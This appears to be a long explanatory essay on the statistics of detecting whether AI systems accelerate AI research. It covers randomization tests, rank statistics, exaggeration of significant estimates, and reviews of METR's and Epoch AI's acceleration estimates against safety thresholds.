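In the eight-team trial, a one-sided p-value below 0.05 means that at most 3 of the 70 possible assignments, including the real one, give a result at least as good as the one observed, since 4 out of 70 is 5.7%. At most three assignments can have a p-value that low. If the sharp null hypothesis is true, the teams' results are the same whichever assignment the lab draws, so its chance of drawing one of those three is at most 3/70, or 4.3%. The same argument shows that the test's false positive rate is at most 5% in any trial.

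The argument holds for any number of teams and any distribution of results, including six teams and a tail index so low that the average is infinite. Like the wild cluster bootstrap, the test keeps a giant result at its actual size in every re-run. This does no harm here because, under the sharp null hypothesis, the team would have had that result in either group. MacKinnon and colleagues say that randomization inference can work well in some cases where even that bootstrap fails.

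The lab has to re-run the assignment the same way it made the original one. If it paired its teams, it re-randomizes only within each pair. If it used constrained randomization, it lists only the splits it would have accepted. If managers moved a team to the other group after the draw, nobody knows which assignments were possible, and the test's guaranteed limit on false positives no longer applies.

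A lab with 30 teams has too many possible assignments to check them all, but it can draw 9,999 at random and add the real one, which makes 10,000. If 311 of the random assignments give a result at least as large as the real one does, the p-value is 312/10,000, or 0.031. Ritzwoller and colleagues explain that counting the real assignment keeps the test valid even though the lab has checked only a sample. For p-values near 0.05, a second sample would usually change the result by only a few thousandths.

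The lab can also adjust for past output. It uses last year's results to predict this year's, ignoring which teams had the system, and runs the test on the prediction errors. The test is still exact, because the new system can't have changed last year's results.

### What one huge win contributes

If the largest result in the eight-team trial had been 4,000 instead of 40, the treated average would have been more than 570 times the control average, but the p-value would still have been 18/70. To match or exceed the observed treated average, an assignment would still have to treat that team and three others whose results total at least 6, and the same 18 assignments do.

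The p-value is the product of two probabilities. Half of all assignments put the team with the huge win in the treated group. In 18 of those 35 assignments, or 51%, the other three treated teams do at least as well as the other three in the real assignment. The p-value is therefore half of 51%, or 26%. However large the win is, it can only halve the p-value, and any further reduction has to come from the results of the other seven teams.

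Several huge wins provide more evidence than one. Suppose a few of the example lab's 30 teams have results far larger than all the others. Under the sharp null hypothesis, the probability that all of these teams have the new system is 50% for one team, 24% for two, 11% for three and just under 5% for four. The lab would therefore need huge wins in four teams with the new system, and none in the control group, for those wins alone to give a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

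### How small the p-value can get

The count of assignments that do at least as well as the real one always includes the real one, so the p-value can't be lower than 1 divided by the number of possible assignments. A two-sided p-value can't be lower than twice that.

| Design | Possible assignments | Lowest one-sided p-value | Lowest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 team against 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
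| 3 teams against 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 matched pairs | 32 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
| 1 team against 29 | 30 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| 4 teams against 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 15 matched pairs | 32,768 | 0.00003 | 0.00006 |
| 15 teams against 15 | 155,117,520 | Below 0.00000001 | About 0.00000001 |

With three teams on each side, or five pairs of teams, no result can be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level, however far the treated teams outperform the controls. A lab that tries the system on one team out of 30 can get a one-sided p-value of 0.033, but only if that team has the best result. Restricting the assignment to well-balanced splits raises the smallest possible p-value. If a lab with eight teams allows only the seven best-balanced splits, its one-sided p-value can't fall below 1/7, or 0.14.

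Ties also raise the smallest p-value the test can produce, because many assignments give exactly the same difference when most teams have zero wins or one. For the example lab, though, the number of assignments isn't the problem.

### Choosing the statistic

The test is valid for any statistic the lab chooses in advance, but some are much better than others at detecting a real effect. Ranks are again less sensitive than averages to the largest result. If the 40 and the 4 in the eight-team trial had swapped groups, the p-value for averages would have risen from 0.26 to 0.57, and the p-value for ranks from 0.23 to only 0.33.

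A *studentized* difference is the t-statistic. Studentizing can change the p-value only when the groups differ in size. When they are the same size, the studentized difference ranks the assignments in the same order as the plain difference, because the total variation among the eight results is fixed and a larger difference between the groups leaves less variation within them.

Ordinary ranks work well if the system helps every team by a similar amount. If it produces large wins in a few teams and does nothing for the others, a statistic that concentrates on the top of the ranking is more powerful. In *Confidence Intervals for Uncommon but Dramatic Responses to Treatment* (2007), the statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed using *Stephenson rank tests* for this situation. The lab picks a number s, looks at every possible set of s teams, and counts the sets in which the best result belongs to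 a treated team. This is the same as giving the team with rank r, counting from the bottom, a score of:

score = number of ways to choose s − 1 teams from the r − 1 teams ranked below it

and adding up the scores of the treated teams. With s = 2 the test is almost identical to the ordinary rank test. With a larger s, scores are close to zero for the lower ranks and rise steeply near the top.

Suppose the five best results among the example lab's 30 teams all belong to treated teams, and the other 25 teams show no difference between the groups. An ordinary rank test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.06. The test with s = 5 counts how many of the 142,506 possible sets of five teams have a treated team with the best result. The count is about 110,600, compared with an average of 71,253 if the treatment had no effect, which gives a p-value of about 0.02.

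According to *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* (2022), Conover and Salsburg showed in 1988 that Stephenson ranks can give the most powerful test for small effects when only a small fraction of people respond, but respond strongly. In *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021), Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues recommend s = 10 after simulating experiments with 120 units. They also cite Conover and Salsburg's finding that an s of 5 or 6 is best when few units respond.

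A lab with 30 teams should prefer the lower figure. The top team's share of the total score is s divided by the number of teams, so with s = 10 it would hold a third of the total. If that team would have had its giant win with either system, the test would mostly measure which group it landed in. In simulations by Caughey and colleagues, adding one unit with an extreme result in both conditions substantially reduced the power of tests with a very large s. The Stephenson test doesn't help in the eight-team trial either. A control team has the second-best result, and with s = 4 the p-value is 22/70, or 0.31.

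If the lab stratified its teams by research area, it has to rank them within each area, and Stephenson scores then give more weight to the larger areas. With s = 5, the top team scores 3,876 in an area of 20 teams but 126 in an area of 10. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) suggests rescaling the ranks and weighting the areas so that the small ones still count.

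A lab that runs all of these tests and reports the lowest p-value will get too many false positives. Kim and colleagues offer a way to combine several statistics that loses less power than a standard correction for multiple tests. For every possible assignment, the lab calculates the p-value from each statistic and records the lowest. The combined p-value is the share of assignments whose lowest p-value is at least as low as that of the actual assignment. The test remains exact because the lab repeats the search for the lowest p-value under every assignment. In a randomized trial of teacher training, the combined test suggested that about half of the trained teachers benefited, whereas a single rank test could suggest that only a small minority did.

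### A confidence interval for the speedup

The same method can test other sharp hypotheses, such as that the system exactly doubled every treated team's result. If it did, dividing the treated results by 2 gives what those teams would have achieved without it, and the two groups should then differ only by chance. In the eight-team trial, the treated results become 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 20. Re-running the assignments with these numbers gives a p-value of 27/70, or 0.39, so a speedup of 2 is compatible with the data.

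A 95% confidence interval contains every trial speedup that the lab can't reject in either direction at the 2.5% level. With 70 assignments, rejection at that level requires the real assignment to rank strictly above or strictly below all the others. The lab can reject a speedup as too low only if every adjusted treated result is above the best control result, which is 4. The lowest treated result is 1, so only speedups below 0.25 are rejected this way. Rejecting a speedup as too high would require every adjusted treated result to be below the worst control result, which is 0. Dividing a positive result by a speedup can't bring it below 0, so the interval runs from 0.25 to infinity.

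If the control team that saved nothing had instead saved half a million chip-hours, the upper limit would have been 80. That limit is hardly more useful, but the change shows how much one team with no savings can affect the limit, and the example lab can expect several control teams with no wins.

Zeros in the treated group cause a different problem. Zero divided by any speedup is still zero, so the hypothesis implies that the system can never produce a win in a team that would otherwise have had none. Division also turns whole counts into fractions. One win divided by 1.1 is 0.91 of a win, so in a rank test, every treated team with one win would drop below every control team with one win as soon as the trial speedup went above 1, and the p-value would jump.

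*Attributing effects* (2012) makes the same point about yes-or-no outcomes, for which a constant effect makes no sense, and proposes estimating how many events the treatment caused. Suppose nine of the example lab's treated teams had a large win and three of its control teams did. If the system caused none of these wins, the probability that at least nine of the 12 winning teams would be in the treated group is 3.0%. If it caused one, 11 teams would have had a large win anyway, eight of them treated, and the probability that at least eight of those 11 would be in the treated group is 6.4%. The lab can reject zero but not one, so it can say with 95% confidence that the system added at least one large win among the treated teams. To convert this into a speedup, the lab would have to assume that large wins arrive independently and at a steady rate, as the intervals for counts do.

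Some statisticians, including Andrew Gelman in *Why it doesn’t make sense in general to form confidence intervals by inverting hypothesis tests* (2011), object to building intervals out of tests. One danger is that the lab may reject nearly every constant speedup if the system helped some teams far more than others. The interval will then look precise, but it will be narrow only because the speedup wasn't constant. The post also relays a report that the economist Guido Imbens separates testing from estimation, recommending a randomization test to establish whether there was any effect and an ordinary estimate, with its own interval, to describe the average effect.

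### What rejecting the sharp null hypothesis establishes

The longest-running criticism of randomization inference is that people don't care about the sharp null hypothesis, which is that the system has no effect on any team. Caughey and colleagues quote the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who called it "uninteresting and academic" in 1935, and Gelman, who made a similar complaint in 2011. A lab wants to know whether the new system raises progress overall, so it needs to test the *average null hypothesis*, that the effects on all the teams average zero. If the system made half the teams more productive and the other half less productive by the same amount, the sharp null hypothesis would be false and the average one true. A lab that correctly rejected the sharp null would then be wrong to announce an acceleration.

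This can happen when the groups are unequal, as in the earlier example where 5 of 30 teams got a system that made their results more variable without changing the average. The real difference then varies more than the re-run differences, because most re-runs move the variable teams into the larger group, where they have less influence on the average. A two-sided test of the plain difference has a false positive rate of about 13%, similar to the ordinary t-test's. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that in extreme cases the rate can approach 100%.

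Studentizing is the usual remedy. Wu and Ding (2018) prove in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* that a randomization test of the studentized difference is exact for the sharp null hypothesis and, in large samples, keeps the false positive rate for the average null hypothesis at or below the intended level. In a simulation by Ritzwoller and colleagues using the earnings of American men and women, the plain test rejected a true hypothesis of equal averages too often, while the studentized test rejected it at about the intended rate. Wu and Ding also find that the plain difference is valid when the two groups are the same size, as they are in the example lab.

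Heavy tails undermine this remedy because Wu and Ding's proof assumes that the average fourth power of the teams' deviations stays bounded as the number of teams grows. For a power law, this requires a tail index above 4, and the example lab is planning for values between 1.3 and 3. With uncapped totals, the lab can therefore test exactly whether the system had any effect, but it can't reliably test whether the system raised the average. Capped totals satisfy the condition, but 30 teams may still be too few to rely on a large-sample guarantee.

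Caughey and colleagues have a different reply that doesn't require a large sample. They prove that a one-sided randomization test is also valid for the hypothesis that the system helped no team, even if it harmed some teams to varying degrees. Harm can only lower the treated results, which makes a high treated average less likely than if the system did nothing. The proof covers the difference in averages, ordinary ranks and Stephenson ranks. A small p-value is therefore evidence that at least one team benefited, which is a stronger claim than that the system had some effect, but still a weak one.

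Their method can strengthen it by finding how many teams benefited. To test whether at most one team did, the lab assumes the worst case, in which the treated team with the best result owes that whole result to the system. It moves that team to the bottom of the ranking and repeats the test. If the result is still significant, the lab can conclude that at least two teams benefited. It then moves the top two treated teams, and so on, until the result is no longer significant. The lab can also do this for benefits above any given size. All the conclusions hold simultaneously at the stated confidence level, without a correction for multiple tests.

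In the invented 12-team trial, the treated teams ran between 50 and 85 experiments each and the control teams between 25 and 50. If the lab moves the team that ran 85 to the bottom of the ranking, an ordinary rank test gives a one-sided p-value of at most 0.047. If the lab also moves the next-highest team, the p-value is about 0.2. So although the two groups hardly overlap, the lab can be 95% confident only that the system increases the number of experiments in at least 2 of the 12 teams.

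Counting the teams that benefited can also lead to the opposite conclusion from the average effect. Caughey and colleagues simulated 120 units, of which 95% gained 2 from the treatment and 5% lost 50, so the average effect was −0.6. Their method's lower bound on the number of units that benefited averaged 36. They see this as a strength, since a few extreme values, perhaps measurement errors, would otherwise hide a treatment that helps most people. But relying on this count could be a serious mistake for a lab whose progress comes mainly from rare large wins. A system that made most teams slightly more productive but steered a few away from breakthroughs would score well on this measure while slowing the lab down.

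### Exact tests with little power

A test with a guaranteed false-positive rate can still often miss a real speedup. In a trial with four teams on each side and no ties, a one-sided rank test is significant at the 5% level only if the treated teams take the top four places, or the top three and the fifth. Even a very good system might not separate the teams that clearly.

With 30 teams the requirements are less extreme but still demanding. Suppose the example lab finishes the year with 22 wins against 15, and the teams' counts vary about as much as they would if wins arrived independently. Re-running the assignment then gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.32, the same as the coin calculation. If six treated teams and three control teams have a large win, the one-sided p-value is 0.21. With eight against three it is still above 0.05, and the result becomes significant only at nine against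 three.

Comparing the total size of wins is less reliable still. If win sizes have a tail index of 1.5 and the new system doubles the size of every win, a control team will still have the largest win in about 26% of trials. When that win is larger than all the others combined, the one-sided p-value for the difference in averages will be above 0.5, despite the doubling. In the invented 12-team trial, where a control team saved 60 million chip-hours, the p-value is 0.53 for totals and 0.002 for the number of experiments run.

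Ritzwoller and colleagues show that with well-behaved data and a large sample, a randomization test has essentially the same power as the best conventional test. When it fails to detect a speedup, that is usually because the data contain too little information, not because of a flaw in the test.

In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had college basketball players take 100 shots each to test whether players are more likely to make a shot after making several in a row. They found no significant evidence of this "hot hand", and many people took that as proof that it doesn't exist. In 2018, Miller and Sanjurjo pointed out that the original statistic was biased, applied exact randomization tests to the same shots, and reported that the hot hand was real. Ritzwoller and Romano then calculated the power of these tests and found that 100 shots per player were too few to detect a realistic effect.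 Miller and Sanjurjo's significant result also disappeared when one player's shots were excluded.

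## How noise comes to be reported as acceleration

Suppose a lab has large wins at a constant rate of five a year, and nothing about its research changes. Next year's count still has about an 18% chance of being at least double this year's. Three wins one year and seven the next would be unremarkable, but on a chart it would look as if research had more than doubled in speed. The count is equally likely to fall by half or more, so the lab will see a change this large more than a third of the time. With 30 wins a year, it would see a doubling less than 1% of the time.

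A lab that has just introduced a new AI system will be tempted to credit the system if research output doubles and blame bad luck if it halves. A randomized trial makes that harder, because the control group goes through the same good and bad years. But in a small trial, noise can still look like a large speedup for a different reason.

### Significant estimates are too large

In *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), Andrew Gelman and John Carlin proposed that researchers calculate two things in addition to power. One is how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign, which here means reporting a slowdown when the system speeds research up. The other is the *exaggeration ratio*, the average factor by which significant estimates overstate the size of the true effect.

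Suppose the true speedup is 1.2 and each group in the example lab can expect about 12 wins. The log of the estimated speedup then has a standard error of about √(1/12 + 1/12), or 0.41. To be significant, the log has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 0.80, so the smallest significant speedup is about 2.2, far above the true one. The trial's power is about 7%. The significant estimates average about 2.6, and about one in ten of them is a slowdown. The exaggeration ratio is 5.3 in logs, which means a 20% gain gets reported as a 160% gain.

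The table shows the same calculation for other true speedups, with 11 wins expected in the control group. The averages are taken on a log scale, regardless of the direction of the effect.

| True speedup | Chance of a significant result | Average significant estimate | Share of significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 5% | 2.7 | Not applicable |
| 1.2 | 7% | 2.6 | 11% |
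| 1.5 | 18% | 2.6 | 1% |
| 2 | 47% | 2.7 | Almost none |
| 3 | 88% | 3.2 | Almost none |

A significant estimate of the speedup from this trial will be around 2.6 whether the system is useless or doubles the lab's research speed, because the size of the estimate depends mostly on the size of the trial. If the true speedup were 1.5, a trial with 78 control wins would have 80% power and its average significant estimate would be 1.58, which is close enough for most purposes.

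The calculation needs a plausible value for the true speedup from outside the trial. If the lab plugs in its own estimate of 2.6, it will get a power of 77% and conclude that it has little to worry about. The exaggeration comes entirely from selection, so if a lab publishes every estimate, significant or not, the overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel out over many trials. But readers usually can't tell whether a lab would have published a disappointing result.

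### More chances to find something

If a lab tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, and the chance of at least one false speedup is 22%. Real outcomes are correlated, since a team that runs more experiments usually writes more code too, so the true figures are somewhat lower. The lab could require a p-value below 0.005 for each outcome, which brings the overall rate back to about 5%, but it would need about 70% more data to keep the same power. It would need less data if it named one main outcome in advance and treated the other nine as background.

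Stopping when the results look good has a similar effect. A lab that tests its results every quarter for a year, and stops as soon as they are significant, has about a 13% chance of a false positive. With monthly tests, the chance is about 20%. The estimated speedup will also be too large, because the lab stops when chance has pushed the result up. A lab that plans four looks in advance can keep the overall false positive rate at 5% by using a significance cutoff of 0.018 at each one.

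The start date matters most when there is no control group. Suppose an analyst has 24 monthly figures from a lab where nothing changed, and splits them wherever the difference between before and after looks most significant, leaving at least four months on each side. The analyst will find a significant change about a quarter of the time, compared with 5% for a date fixed beforehand. The analyst will usually also find a plausible reason for the chosen date, because AI companies release something nearly every month.

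An analyst can report noise as acceleration without running dozens of tests and hiding most of them. If they look at the charts, notice that one measure rose sharply in the spring, and then run a single test on that measure from that date, they have made the same selection by eye.

### Rewarding reported gains

The way companies reward people can make the problem worse. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) models a company in which product teams choose what to test and get credit for the measured impact of what they launch. Measured impact is true impact plus luck. For a fixed amount of testing, a team gets more credit by running many small, noisy tests than a few precise ones, because some of the noisy tests will show a large impact by luck. If a team tested ten useless AI tools in trials as noisy as the 12-win trial, the best result would typically be a speedup of about 1.9.

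Kessler proposes crediting teams with a *posterior mean*, which pulls each estimate toward the average the company expects, and pulls noisier estimates further. One part of Amazon's business switched to this in 2024. Kessler compared five months before the switch with the same five months a year later, and found about 15% fewer tests and standard errors more than 30% smaller. The true impact of the tested ideas also varied more, which suggests that teams had become more ambitious. Launches fell by more than half, but Kessler estimates that the testing became about 60% more valuable. Amazon changed its launch criteria at the same time, so the new scoring may not explain all of these differences, though another part of the business that kept the old scoring showed no such changes.

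*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies bonuses for launching a feature. At the usual cutoff, a useless feature has a 2.5% chance of passing, so testing one is worthwhile for an engineer whenever the bonus is more than 40 times the engineer's own cost of running the test. The paper shows that paying people a share of the long-run value can also fail, because the company can't charge employees for the full cost of a harmful launch, and people who share in the gains but not the losses will gamble. In some of the paper's cases, the best contract includes a launch bonus.

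An AI lab's incentives conflict more than an online shop's. The team that built the new system wants to find a large speedup, and people selling it to customers or investors may want the same. But if the lab has promised extra safeguards once its research doubles in speed, others may prefer an estimate just below that threshold, such as 1.9 times. The simplest protection is to have people with no stake in the result do the analysis.

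### When the whole lab is one unit

Most claims of acceleration come from lab-wide trends rather than from trials. A trend can be very precise. Suppose a lab's score on a capability index has been rising by 15 points a year, a new model comes out each month, and the scores scatter around the trend by about 2 points. If the pace doubles on a known date, six months of models will show a significant change about three times in four. The example lab would have to count wins for years to detect a change as reliably. But the trend covers only one lab, which changed many things besides its AI system.

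Sudden jumps can also look like a faster trend. Suppose the same index keeps rising by 15 points a year, but one unusually large model adds an extra 10 points halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to that year has a slope of about 30 points, so the rate of progress seems to have doubled. A line fitted to the next year would have a slope of 15 again, but those data aren't available yet.

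A total can accelerate even when none of its parts do. Todd gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The growth of AI companies' total revenue rose from 3.2 times a year in 2024 to 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualized 8 times in 2026. OpenAI had been growing by 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic by 10 times, and Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the total. A lab's total output could speed up in the same way if one research area had always grown faster than the rest.

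### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is much more careful than a chart of wins, and it shows how much an investigator can learn from a trend. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free tokens for the work but no payment.

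The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the index. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is:

score = S(α × (C − D))

where S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests together. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. To look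 for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

METR put that ratio at 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes 1, so noise in the scores is an unlikely explanation. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

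The difficulty assumption matters this much because the index has no natural unit. Adding 10 to every score or doubling every score wouldn't change the ratio of the two slopes, but stretching one end of the scale would. If three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 130, the measured rate of progress has doubled. If the tasks at the top are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, the last score should perhaps be 120, which would mean no acceleration. Ho and colleagues warn that difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. Those are also the benchmarks that distinguish the newest models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

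The choice of models matters too. Mowshowitz points out that the data from public models alone could fit a one-time step at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's larger model family, with no lasting change in pace. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to support and raises the estimate to 1.9, from an earlier figure of about 1.7. Outsiders couldn't have made this check, which is a strength of METR's study. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), however, a LessWrong commenter redrew METR's graph and found that a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. The commenter suggested that some of the pattern may be noise that happens to match what people already expected. The same post suggests that two of the unreleased models may be versions of public ones, in which case they wouldn't be fully independent evidence.

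When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from a baseline that was too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would raise the ratio in the same way as an underrated baseline. Other developers can't serve as a control group, since they use AI in their research too.

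METR's conclusion is appropriately imprecise. Most of its team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence makes some acceleration likely, but it doesn't establish that the rate is 2 times the earlier one rather than 1.5. Anyone who is confident of 2 is mostly trusting METR's judgment of the evidence that isn't public.

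### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed, without using a formula, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. It thought that other non-AI factors probably played a part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR lacked decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic's staff didn't agree on it.

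In an interview Brinsa describes, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right, since Anthropic was hiring and adopting better AI systems at the same time.

Anthropic staff also said in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave this little weight, but Cotra found it surprisingly consistent with METR's estimate, calculating that a doubling of overall progress would require researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast at first, and perhaps 10 times as fast by now. The required gain depends heavily on the formula used, so the poll's agreement with one of several possible formulas is weak evidence. The formula that Thomas Kwa cited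 converts a 2.8-fold gain for researchers into 1.8 times the overall pace, so a doubling would need only slightly more than a threefold gain.

The rival explanation from nostalgebraist, that reasoning training sped up progress later at Anthropic than at OpenAI, is harder to dismiss. If AI assistance had added to an earlier speedup from reasoning training, the leading lab's pace should have doubled twice, to about four times the original. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic each show only one doubling, about a year apart. But the same pattern would appear if Anthropic gained little from reasoning training in 2024 and a lot from AI assistance in 2026, and we can't tell from benchmark scores which explanation is right.

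Estimates lose their qualifications as other people use them. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and mentioned well-specified tasks only further down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) turned METR's two estimates into a speedup of 1.7 due to AI. They now all expect AI that outperforms the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, whereas the most bullish of them previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The 1.7 is roughly 2^0.8, which credits AI with 80% of a doubling on a log scale. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the true ratio is 1.3, and 2.4 if it is 3.

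### Epoch AI's tests of the whole field

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined trends more systematically, using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete half the time), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

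A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, whether or not progress has accelerated. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted data they hadn't seen:

1. Fit each curve to the models released up to some date.
2. Predict the scores of the models released over the next six months, and record the errors.
3. Add one more data point to the fit and repeat.
4. Compare the curves' average errors, then check whether leaving out a single observation, or a short stretch of the data, would change the winner.

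On three of the four measures, accelerating curves fit the data better than a straight line. The best fit overall used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI didn't claim a precise rate. It repeated the analysis with four ways of preparing the data, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and reached the same broad conclusions.

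WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models may really not have sped up there, since the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers haven't focused on in training. Epoch AI adds that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

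These tests guard against some of the choices that inflate a trend. Epoch AI picked the six-month horizon beforehand and used the data to choose among many curves. The split between reasoning and other models still benefits from hindsight, since nobody would have proposed it in early 2023. The tests also address only whether progress sped up, not why. Their most useful lesson for a lab may be that a new training method can at least double the pace while AI is doing little of the research.

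Ho and colleagues also found that their index can be used to detect rapid accelerations, including the kind that automated research might cause. Slower changes are harder to detect. In the earlier example of an index with monthly models, a speedup of 1.2 would be significant only about a third of the time after a full year.

### A trial that finds nothing

The opposite mistake is to read a non-significant result as proof that the system doesn't help. If the true speedup is 1.5, the example lab's one-year trial misses it four times in five, even without a lag. If the lab initially considers a speedup of 1.5 and no speedup equally likely, a non-significant result should shift the odds only slightly, to about 54 to 46 in favor of no speedup. With 80% power, the same result would have moved the odds to 83 to 17.

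To show that a system makes little difference, the upper end of the lab's confidence interval has to fall below the smallest speedup the lab would care about. If the system is useless, the lab needs about 33 wins in each group, or a little over two years of the example trial, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. Ruling out a speedup of 1.2 takes about 470 wins in each group, or 31 years, so a lab can't show in a reasonable time that a system has almost no effect.

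Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows a related problem with weak evidence. Anthropic argued in it that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought that the report's evidence didn't establish it, and that it would probably have disagreed based on this evidence alone. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one, which can matter in a small survey. It thought Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

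### Reporting against a threshold

People are tempted to compare a threshold such as 2 with a single number. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version expressed more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

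No available measurement can distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from one of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra later read METR's larger study as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. Given the public interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the ratio is about as likely to be above 2 as below it.

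An interval allows more careful statements, as long as the lab compares it with both 1 and the threshold.

| 95% interval for the speedup | What the lab can conclude |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 2.8 | It can't rule out either no effect or a doubling |
| 1.2 to 2.6 | The system helps, and may or may not double research speed |
| 1.1 to 1.7 | The system helps but doesn't double research speed |
| 2.1 to 4.0 | The system at least doubles research speed |
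| 0.9 to 1.2 | The system has at most a small benefit |

The example lab will nearly always be in the first two rows. Even if the true speedup were 2.5, the lab would need about 220 control wins, or nearly 15 years, for an 80% chance of showing that the speedup exceeds 2. A safety rule that requires the whole interval to be above 2 would therefore almost never take effect in time. If the threshold is meant as a warning, it makes more sense to act when the lab can't rule out a speedup of 2, and accept some false alarms. The lab should choose between these rules before it has a result, since the same interval can support both "not yet shown to have doubled" and "may well have doubled".

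### What a stated prior changes

Kessler's posterior mean is also a useful way to read a single trial. The lab writes down what it believed beforehand as a *prior*, a distribution of plausible speedups, and combines it with the result. On a log scale, with bell curves for both:

updated estimate = prior average + w × (trial estimate − prior average)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + squared standard error of the trial)

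The trial with 12 wins per group gave an exaggerated estimate of 2.6. If the lab had expected a speedup of about 1.3 before the trial, and had been 95% sure it was between 0.8 and 2.1, the weight w would be 0.27, the updated estimate would be about 1.6, and the probability that the speedup exceeds 2 would be 13%. If the lab had expected the same speedup but with a 95% range of 0.33 to 5.1, the updated estimate would be 2.2 and the probability would be 60%.

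The prior can therefore determine the conclusion, which is a reason to state it and show the result under at least two priors. A very wide prior does little to correct for noise. Before 2024, the posterior means from Amazon's central experimentation team assumed implausibly large variation in true impact, so they were nearly identical to the raw estimates. A prior can also be too narrow. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A lab that used this range as a firm prior would have needed an enormous trial to recognize a real doubling. A bell-shaped prior is also risky because it shrinks the estimate of a rare, truly large effect as much as one that was large by luck.

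### Pooling trials across labs

The best prior would come from other trials, but several labs could also combine their results directly, weighting each lab's estimate by its precision, as in the three Copilot trials. Six labs like the example lab would together have 90 control wins in a year. Ignoring lag, that gives 85% power to detect a speedup of 1.5. Each lab alone has at most about 20% power.

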